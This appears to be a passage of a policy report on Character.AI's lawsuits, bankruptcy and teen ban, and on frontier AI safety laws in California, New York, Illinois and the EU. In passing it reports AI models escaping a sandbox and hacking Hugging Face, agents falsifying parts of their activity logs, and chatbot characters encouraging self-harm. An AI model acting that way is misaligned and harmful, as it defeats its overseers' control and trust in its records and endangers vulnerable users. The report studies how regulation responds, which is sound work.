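In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with the app's characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, told senators that one character had acted as his romantic partner and that the app had no way to alert an adult when he mentioned suicidal thoughts (*Testimony of Megan Garcia*, 2025).

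| Date | Warning, lawsuit or rule | What Character.AI did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia files the first suit | Announced pop-ups with a suicide hotline |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue | Released a separate model for teenagers |
| April 2025 | Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, advises against AI companions for anyone under 18 | Stayed open to teenagers |
| May 2025 | A federal judge lets most of Garcia's claims proceed | Stayed open to teenagers |
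| September 2025 | The FTC questions seven companies, more families sue, and Garcia testifies | Stayed open to teenagers |
| October 2025 | California adopts a chatbot law, and senators propose a ban for minors | Announced an end to open-ended chats for under-18s |
| January 2026 | Kentucky sues | Agreed, with Google, to settle with Garcia and other families |
| October 2026 | 40 attorneys general seek safeguards in any sale | Had filed for bankruptcy two days earlier |
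| December 2026 | A judge is due to review the sale | Auctioned the platform without under-18s' accounts |

TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* describes the first changes, which the company announced as Garcia's suit became public. Engineers could hardly have built them in a day, so some of the work probably began earlier.

The December changes came days after the Texas suit, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024). But Futurism reported that the company had already promised the model for teenagers in November, so the Texas suit can't have prompted that plan. After the company promised to make the app safer, Futurism also found characters that encouraged self-harm or eating disorders.

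The ban on open-ended chats, announced on October 29, 2025, was a much bigger change. That August, the company's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, had told *Wired* that his six-year-old daughter loved the app. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators as reasons for the ban, but not the lawsuits or any safety research of its own, as Harrison Dupré notes in *Character.AI, Accused of Driving Teens to Suicide, Says It Will Ban Minors*. The company had a legal reason not to mention the lawsuits. American courts generally don't accept a later safety fix as proof that a product was defective, but a statement linking the fix to a child's death could hurt the company in front of a jury.

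No court or law had ordered Character.AI to exclude teenagers, so the ban was a voluntary commitment, though the company made it under heavy legal pressure. Andy Burrows, who runs the Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity, said the company was "choosing to act now before regulators make them" (BBC's *Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots*). The company faced so many pressures that autumn that nobody can say how much each contributed to the ban. But Common Sense Media's advice in April had not been enough by itself.

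The ban also drew a warning from a bioethics professor at Berkeley that children who suddenly lost a companion might harm themselves, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. The company reduced children's chat time gradually, starting with a limit of two hours a day.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Product liability law makes a company pay for injuries that its defective products cause. A family that sues has to show that the item is a product, that it had a defect, and that the defect caused the injury. The defect can be a flaw in the design, such as a car fuel tank that bursts in a low-speed collision, or a missing warning about a danger. A family suing under strict liability does not have to prove that the company was careless, but a family claiming negligence does.

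Product liability law is hard to apply to software because courts generally don't treat words and ideas as products. A publisher, for example, usually isn't liable when a reader copies a crime from a novel. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred Garcia's suit because users have a right to receive a chatbot's words.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as missing age checks, but not for her claims about ideas the characters expressed. Conway also said she was not ready to rule that the chatbot's output was speech. At that stage a judge has to assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway decided only that Garcia could try to prove them.

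Goldman, a law professor, thinks there is no real line between design and ideas, since nobody can explain why a missing age check is a defect without discussing what the characters say. He also thinks words strung together are obviously speech. FIRE, an American free speech group, adds in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that the First Amendment has blocked similar claims against other media for decades.

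A month later, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites, which made it harder for Goldman to defend his argument that the government cannot require age checks online. His other objections remain unresolved, because the parties agreed to settle before an appeals court could rule on them and other judges do not have to follow Conway's ruling.

Conway also kept Google in the case. She thought the employees' concerns from 2021 could support the inference that Google knew the product was defective. As Goldman points out, Google had not yet had a chance to show what anyone had done about those concerns. Still, even an ignored warning will make it harder for a company to argue later that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

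### What a lawsuit adds to a company's costs

An invented example shows how liability can change a company's decision. Suppose a companion app would lose $10 million a year by excluding minors. Each year its chatbots injure 20 of them, half of the families sue, and the average award is $5 million. If 40% of the suits succeed, the company can expect to pay

20 × 0.5 × 0.4 × $5 million = $20 million a year

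and it saves money by excluding minors. If only 10% succeed, it pays $5 million and does better by keeping them.

Internal documents can raise a lawsuit's chance of success from 10% to 40%. Before a trial, each side can demand relevant records from the other, and an engineer's email describing the danger may persuade a jury. Such records can also reach legislators. In Tech Oversight's *Letter from 500 Parents* (2026), parents cited social media companies' internal documents, revealed through lawsuits, when they urged Congress to reject a child-safety bill they considered weak.

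Companies can often withhold documents and limit damages. Character.AI claimed that Setzer's last messages were trade secrets, and Garcia testified that she had not been allowed to read them. Another mother told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that the company had pushed her family toward private arbitration. The company relied on terms that her son had supposedly accepted at 15, which capped its liability at $100. Settlements like Garcia's also usually keep the evidence from reaching a jury.

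### Waiting for an injury

American courts usually hear claims for damages only from people who have already been harmed. Garcia could not have sued merely because she feared the app might be dangerous, and the company announced its ban 20 months after her son died.

Regulators can act sooner. In February 2023, a year before Setzer's death, Italy's data protection authority ordered another companion app, Replika, to stop using Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. American state attorneys general can sue under consumer protection law without an injured client. In a complaint against Character.AI, Kentucky's attorney general objected to chatbots modeled on characters from the children's shows *Paw Patrol* and *Bluey*.

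New state laws also set some rules in advance. Since January 2026, California has required companies to have a procedure for users who mention suicide, and to remind minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 each time. New York's law, in force since November 2025, has similar requirements, and the state can seek up to $15,000 a day from a company that breaks them. Neither law bars minors from companion chatbots. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on the day he signed California's law, because he thought it might amount to such a ban.

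Lawsuits can protect other children after one has been hurt. They would do little about a disaster too large for any company to pay for, the kind many AI researchers fear most. Laws on catastrophic risk are meant to govern developers' conduct before such a disaster happens.

### Other companies and other chatbots

OpenAI and Meta changed their treatment of minors too. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT, sued OpenAI over his suicide. OpenAI introduced parental controls the next month.

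Publicity was enough to make Meta withdraw embarrassing guidelines, which Reuters had obtained and which allowed its chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed the examples of such conversations and later promised that parents could block its AI characters, according to Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. But it did not suspend teenagers' access to those characters until January 2026, shortly before a trial in New Mexico over child safety on its platforms.

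Both companies still let teenagers use their general-purpose assistants, which can also act as companions. This matters because Character.AI was never most teenagers' main chatbot. In a Pew survey from the fall of 2025, just before the ban, 9% of American teenagers said they used Character.AI, while 59% said they used ChatGPT.

Character.AI has probably lost users since it announced the ban. It had 20 million users then, about 10% of them under 18, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), though some children may have lied about their age. By October 2026 the company reported about 12 million monthly users. Even if all of the roughly 2 million minors had left, they would account for only a quarter of the drop.

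There is no good evidence that young people as a whole use AI companions less than they did before the lawsuits. The practice is still common. In Gallup's 2026 study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% had used AI as a companion, though that figure cannot show a trend without answers to the same question from before the lawsuits. Teenagers who lost access to their characters could have moved to an app with fewer safeguards.

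### Did publicity do the work?

For the most part, the order of events suggests that the lawsuits drew publicity, rather than succeeding only because publicity had already alarmed judges and legislators. The *New York Times* reported Setzer's death as his mother went to court. Common Sense Media (2024) issued a statement that week in response to the suit. Several states, including Illinois, then began investigating, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The surge in web searches for "AI regulation" that Trippenbach and colleagues found in late August 2025 came when the Raines sued OpenAI.

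Campaigners helped bring Garcia's case. Her lawyers included Meetali Jain, who founded the Tech Justice Law Project. The Center for Humane Technology, which had warned about addictive technology for years, supported the case publicly and described the ruling in *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*. Other parents may also have learned from news coverage that they could sue. Garcia might have found it harder to sue without people who already took the danger seriously, but the app had stayed open to teenagers despite years of general concern about chatbots.

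### A company that was losing money anyway

When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, it blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). But *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company's own filings describe a business that was unsustainable even without its legal problems.

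Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). That is about $7 million a month, while its monthly revenue never rose above $5.3 million, so it would have lost money even without legal fees or salaries. Google had also hired back both founders in August 2024, two months before Garcia sued.

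Many AI companies lose money and survive because investors keep funding them. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, cites the chief executive's sworn declaration that lawsuits and regulators scared investors away from Character.AI. An executive has a motive to blame lawsuits rather than the product, but investors do have reason to avoid a company that may owe large damages. The lawsuits probably hastened a failure that was already likely.

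Money troubles explain the ban on teenagers less well, because a company short of revenue would normally want to keep its users. However, the ban may not have cost the company much, since monthly revenue peaked in August 2026, nine months after the ban took effect, as advertising grew.

In the December auction, the little-known Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won Character.AI's platform with a bid of over $32 million. Disney agreed to pay another $20 million for a license and other assets. Investors had valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. A failing startup cannot pay more in damages than it has, so families who sue it may recover little, and the threat of a larger award does little to restrain it.

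The sale excludes the accounts and data of under-18s, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), and the buyer has promised to maintain the company's safety standards. But the attorneys general had already warned that the limits on minors were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them. A bankruptcy judge is due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8. The new owner could let teenagers back in unless the judge or a state makes the limits binding.

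## Binding safety laws for AI developers

A safety law can apply before anyone is hurt, unlike a suit for damages. It sets out what a frontier developer must do before releasing a model and what the developer must report when something goes wrong. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had all adopted such laws by late 2026. California's was the first state law, and the warnings behind it are the easiest to trace.

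### The bill that Newsom vetoed

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047). It covered models trained using more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, developers would have had to determine whether their products could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, maintain a kill switch, and have an outside audit every year.

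Some of the people who had issued the warnings also helped produce this bill. In California, outside groups can sponsor a bill by helping to draft it and campaigning for it. One of SB 1047's sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement eight months earlier. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported the bill, and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it.

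OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Eight California members of Congress wrote to him that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical".

Polls on the bill conflicted. The AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, found that 70% of Californians supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, described it differently in its poll and found 28% in favor and 46% against. Both houses passed the bill by wide margins, but Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

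In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Newsom objected that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". This can't have been his whole reason, because the law he signed a year later has the same computing threshold, and most of its duties apply only to companies above a certain revenue. Industry pressure, or the prospect of holding companies liable for disasters, probably mattered more to him than he said.

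### The expert report and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced he would take advice from a group of experts. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment. In June 2025 the group recommended an approach called "trust but verify". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning in *Trust but Verify*. Premature rules might entrench bad policies, while waiting might leave people exposed, so a law should first produce evidence. Under this approach, companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and the government checks their claims.

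Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, on whistleblowers and public computing. In July 2025 he expanded it to require the largest developers to publish safety information, and said the new requirements drew on the experts' report (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed the bill that September.

This is among the clearest AI examples of expert advice becoming law, since the experts' recommendations reappear in the bill. But the experts had an advantage over people who sign open letters, because the governor had asked for their advice and would have found it awkward to veto a bill based on it. SB 53 was also much easier for companies to accept than SB 1047.

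| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside audits** | Every year | None |
| **Kill switch** | Required | Not required |
| **Reporting a serious incident** | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days |
| **Maximum penalty** | 10% of a model's training computing cost for a first violation that caused serious harm | $1 million per violation |

Some of these cuts came late. ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law* reports that legislators reduced the fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by technology companies. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed the protection for whistleblowers. The law's new protections mainly cover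 employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, so an engineer who trains models, as Jacob Coxon did, might not qualify.

Anthropic supported SB 53 early on. OpenAI and Meta gave it soft support but warned against a patchwork of state laws, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. Industry lobby groups opposed even this version.

### The rules as they stand

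New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed a similar course. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul said that version would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the act in December only after legislators agreed to change it.

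The amendments of March 2026 dropped the ban on unsafe releases. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York went further than California in one respect. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, can write additional rules.

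The EU's AI Act sets duties for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and underlie products such as chatbots. The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations does. Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train GPT-4 is above this threshold but below California's.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
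|---|---|---|---|
| **Strictest duties apply to** | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model above 10²⁶ operations | The same | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| **Main duties** | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models | The same, and file disclosures with the state | Test models, reduce systemic risks, protect models from theft |
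| **Incident reports** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide sales, whichever is higher |
| **Enforcer** | Attorney general | Attorney general and the new office | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| **In force** | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

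Illinois adopted a similar law in July 2026, which takes effect in January 2027. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the law will also require outside audits from 2028, which neither California nor New York does.

The effect of warnings on the European duties is harder to judge. The European Parliament added rules for general-purpose models to the Commission's draft in June 2023. This was three months after the pause letter, but also seven months after the release of ChatGPT, which would have forced legislators to address these models anyway. That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding duties with self-regulation, partly to protect their own AI companies. They failed, and public alarm that year may have been part of the reason.

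In July 2026 the EU amended the Act. High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, now have until December 2027 or August 2028 to comply, according to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus compliance alert*. The amendments did not delay enforcement of the duties on general-purpose models, but gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising many products that companies build on their own models (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

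### Washington's attempts to override the states

While the states were writing these laws, Republicans in Washington tried to block them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Senators had heard mostly about children, artists and the rights of states, so warnings about catastrophe contributed little to that result.

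In December 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Federal Communications Commission had also asked whether it could override those laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and 23 others objected to the inquiry (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025)).

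The House returned to the subject in June 2026, this time with support from both parties. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill to override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) specifies that the override applied to laws on AI development, which would include the duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

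Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) note in *Between Niti and Nyaya* that an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and that Congress had not passed an override by November 2026. The privacy group EPIC has opposed every federal attempt to override state AI laws since December 2025 (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). States can also replace their own laws, as Colorado did with its broader AI Act in May 2026, before the original had taken effect.

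### What companies have done differently

Publishing a safety framework is the easiest duty to check, but most large developers had published one before any state required it, according to METR's 2025 count. SB 53 also requires developers to follow the framework they publish, and nobody outside the companies seems to know whether they do. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing on August 10, 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" (quoted by Mission Local).

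At the hearing on the Hugging Face hack, Jonathan Snow, an official in the governor's emergency services office, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. SB 53 covers four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This category excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

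A stricter official might have read the fourth kind differently. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, not to deceive, and METR found that agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. But lawyers could dispute whether this raised the risk of a catastrophe. If the law is this unclear about the best-known AI accident of the year, companies have wide discretion to decide that they have nothing to report.

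Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the hack. He was running for Congress and had an interest in being right, but the bill's text supports him: it counted a critical failure of a developer's controls as a reportable incident. A report would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, but it might have led to a fuller investigation than the one OpenAI allowed. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research's investigation to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to judge how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

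Companies may have reported other incidents to California. Those reports go to the state, not the public, as KQED points out, and the emergency services office does not have to publish its first anonymous summary until January 2027.

The EU moved faster once its AI Office gained its powers. The office made its first formal requests for information three weeks later, on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about their models' break-ins, but the office judged these insufficient and demanded more, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Representative Casar had also found Anthropic's voluntary answers incomplete, but he could not punish the company, whereas the Commission can fine developers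 for incomplete or misleading information.

A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, warned in September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). That is a greater threat than any in the American state laws, but lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*). Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) explains that the duties begin when a company puts a model on the European market. The Act's definition excludes models still in research and development, and one of the models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released. The Commission can reply that the Act requires companies to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including training.

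By early December 2026, no regulator had announced a fine under any of these laws, and no frontier developer appears to have blamed any of the laws for a late release. American officials did cause delays that summer, but these laws were not the legal basis for them.

### When the rule is to follow your own policy

A law that makes companies follow their own frameworks can be no stricter than the frameworks. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined the version of the framework that OpenAI published in April 2025. They sorted its provisions by force, from allowing, to encouraging or requesting, to demanding or refusing. They also compared the risks it covers with a list of 24 AI risk categories compiled at MIT.

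They found that the framework requests tests for three dangers (biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself) but does not require any tests. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the internal safety advisory group and decides how much to spend on carrying out the framework. He can reject the group's recommendations or decide without it. He may also release more dangerous systems than the framework would normally permit, especially if competitors do so.

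The researchers set a very high bar by testing what a policy strictly requires, since almost any voluntary policy would fail that test. They also say that the chief executive co-leads the board committee overseeing these decisions, but Altman had left that committee in September 2024. A company with a weakly worded policy may still act cautiously, as OpenAI's August pause suggests.

Still, the finding matters more now that California can punish a company for breaking its framework. If the framework lets the chief executive overrule the safety team, doing so doesn't break the law. The law may even encourage companies to make vaguer promises, because it is harder to show that they have broken them. Suppose one company promises to test every model for 30 days and another promises "appropriate" testing. If both stop after 20 days, only the first has clearly broken its framework, although both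 did the same amount of testing.

Companies can also change a framework as long as they publish the new version and explain the change. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

### Old powers and a new subject

Regulators can sometimes act under existing laws. In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according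 to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

Since 1938 the FTC has had the power to stop "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. If a company told customers that its test models were securely contained when it knew they had escaped, the FTC could call that deception, even though no law required the company to contain them.

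The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first offense of this kind. It has to obtain an order first, and can seek penalties if the company then violates it, as the agency did with Facebook. But the order itself can impose heavy requirements, and Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models. Those effects would be larger than any yet traced to SB 53 at a frontier developer.

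The Hugging Face hack probably prompted the investigation, which began in the summer, in the same weeks that state officials reacted to the hack. Coxon's resignation can't explain it because he didn't resign until September. Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI in August (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Alabama's attorney general (2026) issued a subpoena on August 24, and Bonta served one for California on September 29 (California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026)). Years of warnings about such accidents had not produced this kind of agreement between Alabama's attorney general, a Republican, and Bonta, a Democrat, but the accident did.

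An administration could abuse powers this broad, for example by investigating a company whose politics it dislikes. Anthropic had already clashed with the Defense Department that year. The subpoena to OpenAI makes a political motive less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Is the law too slow, too weak or too narrow?

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models until August 2026, more than five years later. California took 23 months from the introduction of SB 1047 to the start of SB 53. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year on Epoch's index, the best models gain about 27 points in 23 months.

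But part of the delay was a political choice. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have brought state AI policy forward by about two years. Once an authority has powers, it can use them quickly, as the AI Office and the attorneys general did in August. New York's new office can also update its rules without waiting for the legislature.

Enforcement is a more serious weakness. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Newsom himself said that the law "does a little, not enough." Its maximum fine is $1 million, less than the estimated $4 million to $15 million of computing that OpenAI used to investigate the hack. The EU can impose much larger fines, since 3%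 of sales would be €600 million for a company that sells €20 billion a year. But its AI Office may be understaffed. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

Companies have influenced the laws, as the cuts in California and New York show. Experts also move between the two sides. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues disclose that Cuéllar now works at Anthropic and that one of their advisers has joined OpenAI. In the quarter when California passed SB 53, Meta spent $5.8 million on federal lobbying, and Anthropic and OpenAI each spent about $1 million, a record for each (Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*).

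But the companies could not stop SB 53, partly because they disagreed with one another. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, now says that California should strengthen SB 53. Industry influence is also a poor reason to prefer voluntary promises such as the White House accord, because the companies decide nearly everything in them.

Developers outside a law's reach are the hardest problem. A state law can affect companies elsewhere if they want customers in the state. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market, as Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many companies to follow the strictest common standard everywhere instead of a separate system for each state. EU rules similarly cover any company that offers a model in Europe, and the EU's first requests went to more than 30 providers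 from several regions.

This works less well for models that anyone can download. Wiener told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle" because so many of these models are already available, often from overseas. A developer with more efficient training methods could also build a dangerous model using fewer than 10²⁶ operations, as critics of SB 1047 argued (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace). And many countries have little to enforce. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026), led by researchers in China and Britain, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents.

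The best downloadable models are currently some months behind the leading closed ones, so a law that binds only the leading companies still covers the most capable systems. But if the law slowed those companies, other developers would catch up sooner. None of the four laws has tested this, because none limits how fast a company may develop AI.

In early December 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill with "speed limits" on AI development (CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*). Governor Gavin Newsom leaves office in January, so if the legislature passes the bill, his successor will decide whether to sign it.
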